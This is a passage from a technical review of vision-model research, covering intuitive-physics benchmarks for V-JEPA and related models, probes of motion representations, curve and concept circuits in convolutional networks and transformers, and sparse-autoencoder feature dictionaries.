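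The matched pairs matter even more. In the object-permanence videos, surprise averaged about 0.56 and was only 0.008 higher for the impossible video than for its partner. The standard deviation between scenes was larger, at 0.012 to 0.016. When the researchers compared videos without pairing them, the error rate on IntPhys's private test set rose from below 0.3% to between 19% and 30%, even when they scored each video by its maximum surprise, which suits single videos better. People's error rates on single videos were 24% to 38%. For continuity violations that happened behind a screen, V-JEPA's error rate was 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

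### Data, size and masks

Garrido and colleagues then trained V-JEPA separately on each of the three collections that make up its usual data. HowTo100M, about 15 years of tutorial videos, gave the best results, while the short hand-movement clips of Something-Something left the model almost at chance. Because the collections differ in size as well as content, the researchers also trained on random portions of HowTo100M. With 0.1% of it, or 128 hours, accuracy was still above 70% on every IntPhys principle.

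The 128 hours of training video are the "one week of unique video" in the paper's summary. That figure limits only the variety of the data. Each run went through the 128 hours roughly 2,000 times, processing the equivalent of about 30 years of video, so the training is not comparable to an infant's week of experience.

Larger encoders tended to do better, but one with 115 million weights still exceeded 85% accuracy. The choice of mask mattered less than it does for action classification. V-JEPA normally hides large regions for the whole length of a clip. Hiding random patches instead lowered accuracy by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on action classification. Hiding the last quarter of each clip in addition to the usual regions makes training more like the test, but it seemed to lower accuracy slightly.

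Garrido and colleagues conclude that prediction in a learned representation space is the key ingredient. The ablations don't test this directly, because every version of V-JEPA predicted representations. The evidence is the comparison with VideoMAE-v2, which learned from different data. Isolating the effect of the prediction target would require training both models on the same videos and running the surprise test on each.

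### Harder videos, and video from children

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made a harder benchmark with 1,416 photorealistic videos from a game engine. Objects disappear behind obstacles or because the camera turns away, and they stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests. These are the scores on the main set, in percent, with scores on the original IntPhys for comparison:

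| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | An autoencoder's code for the image | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | | 96.4 |

The older benchmark separates the objectives less clearly than the first comparison suggested. Cosmos, a video generator that predicts future frames in compressed form, scored within two points of V-JEPA 2. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos as pixel prediction because its compressed code comes from a network trained to reproduce images. We therefore can't generalize from VideoMAE-v2's low score to every model that learns from pixels, although Cosmos is an intermediate case and its training data and size also differ.

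Every model scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, even though the researchers tried about a dozen settings for most of them and reported the best. Limited memory is one likely reason. The predictive models handled 16 frames at a time in the original tests, so when an object disappears for a long time, either the frames that showed it are dropped or the frames must be spaced so far apart that movement becomes jerky. The models were also near chance when the camera stayed still, so camera movement isn't the whole explanation. The benchmark shows that success on simple scenes doesn't carry over to complex ones, but it doesn't show whether the main obstacle is memory, realism or knowledge of physics.

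Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether the training videos were the problem. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A masked autoencoder trained on the same recordings scored 53%, V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours, scored 52%. (Bordes and colleagues' higher figure for V-JEPA 2 presumably reflects different test settings.)

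Su and colleagues suggest that networks may need information about their own movements and actions as well as images. Children push and drop objects as well as watching them. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because all four models scored near the bottom of the scale, where a real difference between training sets could easily go unnoticed. The tutorial-trained model comes from the group of Garrido and colleagues' models that exceeded 70% on every principle in the original IntPhys, so its score of 54% doesn't mean that it learned nothing about objects from video. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees, and none of the models they compared had access to actions.

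### Where physics becomes readable

Surprise is a single number computed at the end of prediction, so it doesn't show where in the network the relevant information appears. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for that information by training probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They used labelled IntPhys videos to train the probes to distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

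In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose abruptly to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder. Joseph and colleagues call this part of the network the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably.

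Probes that detected shuffled frames also showed a jump at that depth, but probes that counted objects, classified ImageNet photographs or recognised actions in short clips did not. Detecting shuffled frames and detecting impossible events both require comparing moments across a clip, while a single frame may be enough to count objects.

The researchers also measured motion, using simulated videos of one ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction reliably only from the transition onwards. This is probably because a faster ball changes more of the picture between frames, whatever its position or direction, so averaging over all patches preserves the evidence of speed. Detecting direction requires comparing different parts of the picture as well as different times.

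Before that point, the early layers contain traces of direction, but these are tied to particular locations and spread over many patches. Joseph and colleagues found that a probe trained on one half of the frame worked well on the other half only after the transition. Direction also became readable from individual patches. The abrupt change is therefore in how the network arranges information about direction, so that the same code works across the frame.

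### A circular code for direction

A single number is a poor code for direction, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but almost the same direction. Two numbers, the sine and the cosine, avoid this by placing every direction on a circle. Joseph and colleagues modelled each unit's activity $y$ for a ball moving in direction $\theta$ as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta.$$

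A unit with $\beta_{\cos} = 0$ and $\beta_{\sin} = 1$ is most active at 90 degrees and least active at 270. Around the transition, most units in the layers the researchers examined followed such a curve, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. The researchers compare this to how populations of neurons in the primate visual cortex represent motion.

The code takes up much more than two dimensions of the representation. To estimate how many, the researchers trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until nothing was readable. At the transition, they had to remove 40 to 50 features before direction was unreadable, and about 20 for the distinction between possible and impossible.

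Changing the represented direction also required a broad intervention. Joseph and colleagues took videos of balls moving in all eight directions and edited the representations to make them all read as 90 degrees. They measured the result with a separate probe trained on other videos, whose readings were on average 83 degrees from the target before the edit. Editing the dimensions found by one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, while using 20 probes reduced it to 12 degrees. The edit therefore generalises from one probe to another, but the researchers didn't measure whether it changes V-JEPA 2's predictions about the ball.

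### Separate codes, shared attention

Joseph and colleagues compared the dimensions used by the direction probes with those used by the plausibility probes, which separate possible from impossible videos, and found almost no special relationship. In a layer near the transition, the direction probes used 136 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, so by chance they would capture 13.3% of any unrelated set. They captured 12.9% of the dimensions used by the plausibility probes. This suggests that V-JEPA 2 doesn't work like a video game's physics simulator, which stores each object's velocity once and uses it for everything.

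The researchers conclude that the network has a separate representation for each task instead of a shared set of physical variables. The overlap rules out a simple version of sharing, in which the plausibility probe reads the direction code directly. But a network could use direction to compute whether a trajectory has reversed and store the result in new dimensions, which would still leave the two codes nearly at right angles. Many of the impossible videos also show an object vanishing or changing shape, which a network could detect without representing the direction of motion.

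The two abilities do depend on some of the same attention. At the transition, some heads attend mostly to tokens close by in space and time, while others attend over long distances. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby tokens in these layers and measured how well probes could still read three kinds of information. Direction is scored by $R^2$, the fraction of variance explained, and the other two by percentage accuracy:

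| Attention blocked | Direction | Possible or impossible | ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking attention within three time steps reduced the plausibility probe's performance almost to chance, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. The combined block left direction nearly impossible to read out but preserved some ability to detect impossible events. The two abilities therefore rely on local attention in different ways, which is further evidence that plausibility detection isn't based on direction alone.

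The damage is selective only when the block is small. Extending it to 13 patches and 6 time steps reduced ImageNet accuracy to 11.2%. The experiment also didn't test blocking distant attention, so it shows that local attention is necessary for this information, but not that it matters more than long-range attention.

### Why surprise and probes disagree

The largest VideoMAE-v2 shows the same transition as V-JEPA 2 when researchers train probes on it, but it scored only 59.4% on the IntPhys surprise test. Probing and the surprise test use the same kind of videos but measure different things.

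A probe receives labels and representations of the whole clip, including the moment when something impossible happens. It can use the labels to learn whatever distinguishes impossible clips from possible ones, such as a cube in the early frames and a cone in the later ones. High accuracy shows that the encoder retained the evidence, but it doesn't show that the network treats the event as unlikely.

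The surprise test uses no labels. A network passes if its prediction is closer to the possible outcome than to the impossible one, and it can fail even if it has kept track of the object. Suppose a network trained with squared error is predicting pixels, and a ball is behind the screen but its exact position is uncertain. A particular pixel has a 30% chance of showing the ball (1) and a 70% chance of showing the background (0), so the best prediction is 0.3. If the screen drops and the ball covers that pixel, the absolute error is 0.7. If the ball has vanished, the error is only 0.3, so the impossible outcome gets the lower surprise.

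In the second pair, where no ball went behind the screen, the prediction is 0 and a ball that appears from nowhere gives an error of 1. The network gets this pair right and the first one wrong, so it scores 50%, even though its predictions depend on whether a ball appeared earlier. A representation target could avoid the problem if it records that a ball is present without specifying every pixel. This may be why V-JEPA does better, but nobody has shown that this problem explains VideoMAE-v2's errors.

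Joseph and colleagues connected the two tests by freezing V-JEPA 2's encoder, training a new predictor on each layer's representations, and measuring surprise. The middle layers gave the best results, as they had with the probes. But even the first layer did well, although probes there could barely distinguish possible from impossible. The researchers think the new predictor itself learned what that layer lacked. A good surprise score therefore depends on the encoder and predictor together, and a weakness in either may cause a bad one.

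The obvious next experiment is to train the same kind of predictor on VideoMAE-v2's frozen middle layers. If surprise then separated possible from impossible videos, the pixel-trained encoder's features would contain the necessary information, and the problem would lie in how VideoMAE-v2 originally made predictions. The current results support only the claim that V-JEPA's predictions favour possible outcomes in simple scenes more reliably than VideoMAE-v2's do, not that pixel training fails to teach an encoder about physical events.

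### The velocity blind spot

V-JEPA's encoder processes several frames together, but some newer models encode each frame separately. One is LeWorldModel (LeWM), a latent-prediction model for planning actions, which learns to predict the next frame's representation from those of recent frames and an action. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a target computed from a single frame can't contain velocity.

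The argument takes only a few steps. Without motion blur, an image $o_t$ depends on where things are, $q_t$, and not on how fast they are moving. If $g$ is the process that draws the image, the representation is

$$z_t = E(o_t) = E(g(q_t)),$$

which is a function of position alone. Two frames with a pendulum at the same angle, one swinging left and the other right, are identical, so any encoder gives them identical representations. More data or a larger network can't change this. The theory of slow and predictable features concerns which parts of the input an encoder favours, whereas here the information never reaches the encoder.

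Suppose a puck at position 0 is equally likely to be moving one unit left or one unit right per frame. A predictor that receives only the current representation minimizes its expected squared error by predicting position 0, as if the puck were standing still. Planning has a related problem when the goal is a single image, because a plan that stops the puck at the goal gets the same score as one that sends it through at full speed.

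A predictor that receives several frames can compute velocity by comparing positions, and LeWM's predictor receives three. Zhang and colleagues tested the released LeWM models on four tasks: pushing a block, moving a two-link arm, handling a cube and moving between two rooms. Yet linear probes for velocity had an $R^2$ of about zero, whether they used one, two or three frames, while probes for position reached 0.94 to 0.98.

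The proof explains only the single-frame result, because with more than one frame, subtracting one position from the next gives the velocity. Imprecise position readings may explain the other results. At an $R^2$ of 0.95, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%, of the spread in positions. If an object moves much less than that between frames, the difference between two readings may be mostly error.

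Representing velocity may also do little to improve the model's predictions on its training tasks. In the block-pushing task, the default settings stop the block as soon as nothing is pushing it. Zhang and colleagues changed this setting so that objects would coast, then ran the simulation twice from the same position with opposite velocities. The true paths ended more than 230 pixels apart, but the model's forecasts separated by less than 1% of the true separation. The forecasts were wrong in the altered simulation, but the model had been trained in one where objects did not coast.

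Their remedy, TI-JEPA, splits the representation into a pose code, computed from one frame, and a motion code, computed from the differences between the pose codes of three successive frames. The small network that produces the motion code has no constant terms, so identical frames always give a motion code of zero. The predictor receives both codes and the action, and is trained to predict both codes for the next step, which makes velocity part of the target.

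The researchers trained small versions of TI-JEPA on a free-moving ball, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. A probe's velocity estimates from the motion code had a correlation with true velocity of 0.57 for the ball, 0.88 for the pendulum and 0.30 for the cart-pole, compared with roughly zero to 0.11 for a single-frame representation. With a larger transformer encoder, the cart-pole correlation rose to 0.91. On a task that required stopping at a goal, with the plan updated at every step, TI-JEPA finished 23%, 55% and 64% closer to the goal, respectively, than a model whose predictor received only the current frame's representation.

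Zhang and colleagues call that comparison matched for memory because neither predictor receives past frames directly. But TI-JEPA's motion code summarises three frames, which gives it information the other model lacks. A predictor with an ordinary three-frame history, as in LeWM, is a more demanding comparison. In a run that included one, TI-JEPA finished closer to the goal on the cart-pole task (0.175 against 0.240) but farther away on the ball (0.276 against 0.234) and pendulum (0.175 against 0.153) tasks. TI-JEPA's clearest advantage is that researchers can read motion from a known part of the representation.

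The remedy has not yet worked as well on the existing benchmarks. On images of the two-link arm, probes couldn't recover true velocity from TI-JEPA's motion code either, and in the original block-pushing task, none of the models could move the block much closer to its goal.

The proof doesn't apply to V-JEPA or V-JEPA 2, whose encoders combine frames, and Joseph and colleagues could read both speed and direction from V-JEPA 2. A model trained to predict pixels instead of latents would also fail to represent velocity if it encoded each frame separately, because the pixels of a single frame don't contain it.

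## Units and circuits that build visual features

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not how the network computed it. To learn how, researchers study units and the weights between them. A unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers in a layer's output. In a convolutional network, each unit has a value at every position in the image. A circuit is a set of units or features together with the weights that connect them.

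### Finding what a unit responds to

The simplest way to study what a unit detects is to collect the images that activate it most strongly. These images can be misleading, because they may share several properties besides the one the unit detects. Many of the top images for one well-studied unit are photographs of clocks, although the unit responds to curves.

Feature visualisation creates an image for the unit instead. It starts from noise and changes the pixels to solve

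$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \; a_k(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ and $R$ penalises unnatural images, such as those full of fine noise. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient adjusts the pixels instead. If a unit computes the brightness of a left pixel minus that of a right pixel, the procedure brightens the left one and darkens the right one, producing an edge. Everything it adds raises the activation, so the image shows what causes the unit to respond. However, it shows only the extreme case, and a unit may respond weakly to something quite different.

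Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives a score instead of a picture. It uses images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each of many concepts, such as "dog" or "striped". For each unit, it marks the positions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5% across the dataset. With $M_k(x)$ for that region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ for the region people marked as concept $c$, the score is

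$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels, the unit's region covers 80, and they share 60. The union is 120 pixels, so the score is 0.5. If the unit also marks 40 pixels of a car in a second image without a dog, the union grows to 160 and the score falls to 0.375. The method can test thousands of units automatically, but only for concepts that someone has labelled. A high overlap also doesn't show that the concept causes the response.

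### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most thorough study of a small group of units is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which examined ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. Each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation, largely regardless of colour, brightness or texture, although the network was not explicitly trained to detect curves.

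Feature visualisation produced curves for each of these units. To check weaker responses, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units responded to them. Images that activated the unit strongly nearly always contained curves, but most activations were weak, and he had noticed no curve in many of the images that caused them. Weighted by activation strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. Tracing which earlier units had contributed to the activations revealed faint curves in some images that the labelling had missed.

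Next, they measured tuning curves, which plot a unit's activation against a property of the image. They rotated photographs that activated each unit. As the curve in a photograph turned away from one unit's preferred orientation, that unit's response faded and the next unit's rose. Drawings of curves allowed finer control, and the best ones activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations.

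### How the weights assemble a curve

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced these units back to simpler detectors of lines and curves in the layer before. Each unit adds up the earlier units' activations over a 5 by 5 grid of positions, and a function called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero:

$$a_t(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_s \sum_{\delta} W_{s \to t}(\delta)\, a_s(p+\delta)\Big)$$

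Here $a_s$ is an earlier unit's activation, $\delta$ runs over the 25 positions in the grid, and $W_{s \to t}(\delta)$ is the weight at each one. For an earlier detector with the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc. The unit therefore responds to small pieces of curve at the points where a larger curve would pass. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc.

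In a simplified version, five positions on the arc have a weight of 1. A matching curve activates the earlier detector at all five, for a total of 5. A straight line might activate it at two, for a total of 2. A curve bending the other way gives a negative total, which becomes zero. The other units in the family have nearly the same weights, rotated to match their orientations.

To test this explanation, the researchers built replacement curve units with weights set by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that these units approximated the originals' responses to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. The replacements were less robust to changes in colour and texture, so the explanation captures the main algorithm but not everything that training added. The curve units feed later units that detect circles and spirals, though these connections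 don't show how much the network's final labels depend on curves.

Olah and colleagues found a circuit for detecting dog heads that spans four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other and then join in units that respond to both. ImageNet's labels include over a hundred dog breeds, so a network trained to predict them benefits from devoting many units to dogs.

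### Superposition and the missing orientations

Many units don't have a single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found a possible reason when they traced the output of a car-detecting unit into the next layer. The network spread the signal over several units that mainly detected dogs, instead of passing it to another car unit. They call this superposition, where a network stores features as combinations of units and can therefore represent more features than it has units.

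Two units can represent three features in this way. A dog facing left might activate only the first unit, giving (1, 0), a dog facing right only the second, giving (0, 1), and a car both, giving (1, 1). A later unit can detect the car by computing $\max(0, u_1 + u_2 - 1)$, which is 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. Another can detect the left-facing dog with $\max(0, u_1 - u_2)$. The scheme fails if both dogs appear together, because their combined code is the same as the car's, so it works best for features that rarely occur together. Each of the first two units responds to both a dog and a car, so someone who examined these two units one at a time would find no car detector.

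Superposition also affected the curve detectors. Their tuning curves left gaps at some orientations, and units that respond to two orientations partly filled those gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating mixed units, to look for features spread across units. Some of the features it found matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in the gaps. The autoencoder split one double-curve unit into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. As Gorton increased the pressure for sparsity, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an artifact of the method.

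Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how common they are. The features were also less local than expected. Gorton first analysed only one of the layer's parallel branches, but a later analysis of all the branches found no feature that lay entirely within that one. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread over more than one layer. The ten curve units were therefore an incomplete list of the network's curve features, although each had been studied carefully.

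### CLIP's multimodal neurons

The clearest case of a training target shaping individual units comes from CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP models with convolutional encoders. One unit near the output responds to photographs of spiders, photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

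The training target may explain this. A photograph, a drawing and a poster can all have captions that mention Spider-Man, so giving them similar representations helps CLIP find the right caption. Linking a photograph to a written name does little to help a network predict ImageNet labels. But CLIP also trained on far more images than InceptionV1, including more drawings and writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

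Text in an image can override other evidence when CLIP classifies it. When the researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. The encoder may still have represented the apple, since the test forced a choice between short category names and the picture contained both an apple and the word "iPod". Single units don't explain everything CLIP can do. It can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city.

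*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann et al., 2023) reports similar units in a language model that had learned from text alone and received images through an adapter. Units that connect pictures with words can therefore form without CLIP's contrastive objective. The experiment still involved a text target, so it doesn't show whether such units would form without one.

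### Concept circuits in three transformers

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, and most units in a transformer have mixed meanings. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) therefore traces connections between learned features instead of units. It compares three Base vision transformers with 16-pixel patches: CLIP, DINO and a model trained on ImageNet labels.

Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the small networks that process each token separately after attention. It converts the input $x^l$ of the small network at layer $l$ into a list of feature activations $z^l$, most of them zero, and estimates that network's output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

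$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} z^{l'}$$

The function $\phi$ sets small values to zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat y^l$ plus a penalty on the number and strength of active features. Each feature has a vector that detects it and vectors that it writes to later layers. To measure the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, the researchers add up the vectors that $s$ writes to the layers in between and take the dot product of the sum with the vector that detects $t$.

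A large dot product means little if the two features never occur together, so Yanlin Chen and colleagues multiply it by the fraction of cases in which both are active. A dot product of 2 between features that are active together 30% of the time gives a score of 0.6, while a dot product of 5 between features that are active together 1% of the time gives 0.05. The researchers describe the resulting map as independent of the input, but this is true only of the dot products. The scores also depend on the images used to measure how often features are active together.

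To test whether the models use these connections, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most strongly connected features for each class with their average values. These are the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model | No ablation | Ten random features | Ten features chosen by dot product | Ten features chosen by full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 66 | 48 | 22 |
| DINO | 76 | 73 | 67 | 62 |
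| Labels | 70 | 66 | 60 | 44 |

The features with the highest full scores mattered most in all three models, though the effect in DINO was modest. Removing random features changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

A second test used photographs in which the background is a misleading cue. A classifier built on another CLIP model correctly identified 48% of waterbirds pictured on land. The researchers traced circuits for images with water and with land behind the bird, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two sets of circuits. Accuracy rose to 71%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered it to 22%. The classifier was therefore using features found in the circuits, and most of those removed probably represented the background.

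The layers were connected differently in each of the three models. CLIP's strongest connections were among its late layers, and its connections in the middle layers were weak. DINO's strongest connections were between early and middle layers, where many features represent colour and texture. In the label-trained model, most connections were between neighbouring layers, and a feature for cats appeared by layer 8 of 12.

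Yanlin Chen and colleagues suggest that these patterns explain why CLIP generalises well to new categories and why DINO transfers well to tasks such as segmentation, but they don't test this. One test would be to weaken CLIP's late connections and check whether its accuracy fell more on unfamiliar datasets than on ImageNet. The study also has only one model per objective, and CLIP was trained on different data from the others, so the patterns may not come from the objectives.

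The method may contribute to the differences. The researchers chose the transcoder's settings using a CLIP model and applied them to all three models. Also, attention carries information between patches, and the transcoder captures it only indirectly. If DINO's advantage in segmentation comes from how it groups patches, much of the explanation could lie in attention, which these maps mostly leave out.

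### Circuits for abstract concepts

Anger has no fixed appearance, but an icon can suggest it with a flame and a frowning face. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how CLIP and DINOv2 get from such cues to an abstract concept. Metonymy means using one thing to stand for something related to it. They analysed 3,000 icons in three equal groups: pictures without the concept's name, pictures with it, and images that were mostly the written name.

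They trained a separate transcoder for each layer. For each image, they started from the score for the correct concept and worked backwards, dividing credit among the features that had raised it. For example, if two features contribute 3 and 1, they get 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit, and each passes its share back to earlier features in the same way. The transcoders were fairly accurate substitutes for the original computations. With all twelve in place, CLIP gave the same top answer for 90.2% of the icons.

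In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes had the largest share of the credit at every layer, while the shares for objects, abstract ideas and text grew gradually with depth. When an icon contained the written name, a distinct set of paths led from simple visual features such as dark strokes to features for text. DINOv2 had a similar overall progression, but its paths through text features were much weaker.

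This difference fits the training targets, since training on captions rewards CLIP for reading text in images, while DINOv2 receives no text input. However, Ding and colleagues had to trace the two models from different starting points. For CLIP, they used the text representation of the concept's name. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so they used the average representation of other icons for the same concept or a combination of related features. Starting from a word may favour paths through text features. Fan and colleagues' DINOv2 models learned to read when trained on images with enough writing, so a weak text path here doesn't show that the objective limits reading.

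To test whether the circuits mattered, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the most important paths. At the highest noise level, the loss on the correct concept rose by between 1.45 and 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. A rise of 2 cuts the probability of the correct concept by a factor of about seven. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit raised the loss by less than 0.006. That may be a weak control, because about 95% of features are inactive for any given image and a random choice would include many of them.

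A recovery test on CLIP is more informative. Keeping only the circuit and disrupting everything else did no better than keeping a random set of features the same size. Also restoring the most active 4% of the other features returned the score for the correct concept to 98% of its original value, but the score stayed below 25% when a random set replaced the circuit. The circuit is therefore necessary for the answer but not sufficient.

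The training captions don't easily explain which cues the circuits use. Across concepts, a cue's share of the credit had an average correlation of only about 0.07 with how closely the cue and the concept were associated in the captions. Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuits reflect CLIP's internal organisation more than simple word statistics. But errors in labelling the features could also weaken the correlation, and CLIP can learn a connection between two images from captions that don't name the cue. The results come only from icons, which follow shared conventions and have little background, so they may not apply to photographs.

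### Features that recur and features that depend on the target

Edge-like filters in the first layer are the features most likely to form under any objective, since they appear in almost every network trained on natural images. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four convolutional architectures, along with units that respond to fine patterns on one side of their receptive field and smooth ones on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen of these units in one InceptionV1 layer, where they seem to help locate the boundary between an object and a blurred background. Both types of unit also appeared in networks trained to label scenes instead of objects.

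Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. The networks they list were all image classifiers, so the recurrence suggests that the features don't depend much on architecture or on the particular set of labels, but it doesn't show that they would form in networks trained to predict pixels or representations. V-JEPA 2 offers a partial parallel, because its units' preferred directions of motion cover the full circle, much as the curve detectors cover orientations, but nobody has traced the weights that produce this tuning.

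The evidence for transformers is less specific. Ding and colleagues found features for colour and simple shape in the early layers of both CLIP and DINOv2, but two features labelled "black" may not compute the same thing. Shekhar and colleagues measured a difference between the early layers of MAE and those of the joint-embedding models. This could mean that predicting pixels leads to different low-level features, or to the same features at different strengths. Neither of the 2026 circuit studies included a model trained to predict pixels.

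The training target's effect on features is easier to see in later layers. Units that respond to both a picture of something and its written name appear in networks trained with text, and detailed dog circuits appear in networks trained on labels that distinguish breeds. Training on labels can also lead a network to use accidental cues. In the label-trained transformer, Yanlin Chen and colleagues found strong connections from graffiti to the class "freight car" and from bird feeders to "hummingbird".

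Findings about one circuit generalise best to similar units. The weights of the curve detectors rotate with their preferred orientation, so understanding one unit explains much of how the other nine work. Even so, the researchers expected to study those ten units for a week, and the work took months. Newer methods can trace thousands of features, but they depend on a transcoder's approximation and on short labels for what each feature means. To show that several objectives produce the same circuit, researchers would need to train the same architecture on the same images with each objective, find the circuit in every network, and confirm by ablation that it has the same function.

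## Dictionaries of features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder represents each vector at one layer of a network as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. It does not approximate part of the network's computation, as the transcoders in the circuit studies of CLIP and DINOv2 do. The dictionary has many more features than the vectors have dimensions, to allow for superposition. Training uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

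### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compute a token's feature activations, $f(x)$, and its reconstruction, $\hat x$, as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Their tokens have 768 numbers and their dictionaries have 24,576 features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

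$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1,$$

where the second term is the sum of the activations and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. A top-k autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations, which fixes the number of active features in advance.

Suppose a patch token has only two numbers, $x = (3.1, 3.9)$, and the dictionary has three directions: "fur" $(1, 0)$, "edge" $(0, 1)$ and "ear" $(0.6, 0.8)$. Without offsets, the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the token, which gives 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With $k = 1$, only "ear" stays active, and the decoder returns $4.98 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, or about $(2.99, 3.98)$, with a squared error of 0.02. "Fur" and "edge" together could reproduce the token exactly, but $k = 1$ allows only one feature. The penalty also favours the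 single feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.52 for "ear" alone and 0.70 for "fur" and "edge" together. When descriptions fit about equally well, the sparsity constraint or penalty therefore favours the sparsest, which need not be the one a person would choose.

To change one feature without losing whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, Stevens and colleagues decode the altered activations $f'(x)$ and add the original reconstruction error back. The edited token is

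$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(f'(x) - f(x)\big).$$

Setting "ear" to zero in the example leaves $(0.11, -0.08)$, the part of the token that the feature didn't explain. The remaining layers, or a classifier on top of them, then run on the edited token.

### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2's Base model from 1.4 million ImageNet images. With 8 active features per token, the dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the tokens. Each feature's vector had to be a weighted average of real tokens, a constraint meant to make the dictionary more consistent between training runs.

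The researchers then measured which features linear probes use for classification, segmentation and depth. Because a token is approximately the sum of its features, the output of a linear probe is a sum of contributions from those features. If feature $k$ has activation $z_k$ and direction $d_k$, and the probe has weights $w$, the feature's average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_k]\,(d_k \cdot w).$$

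A feature with a mean activation of 0.1 and a dot product of 5 has a contribution score of 0.5. These scores describe probes trained on DINOv2's output, so they don't show that DINOv2 needed the same features to lower its own loss. Classification used the most features and depth the fewest, probably because a classifier for 1,000 classes has more outputs.

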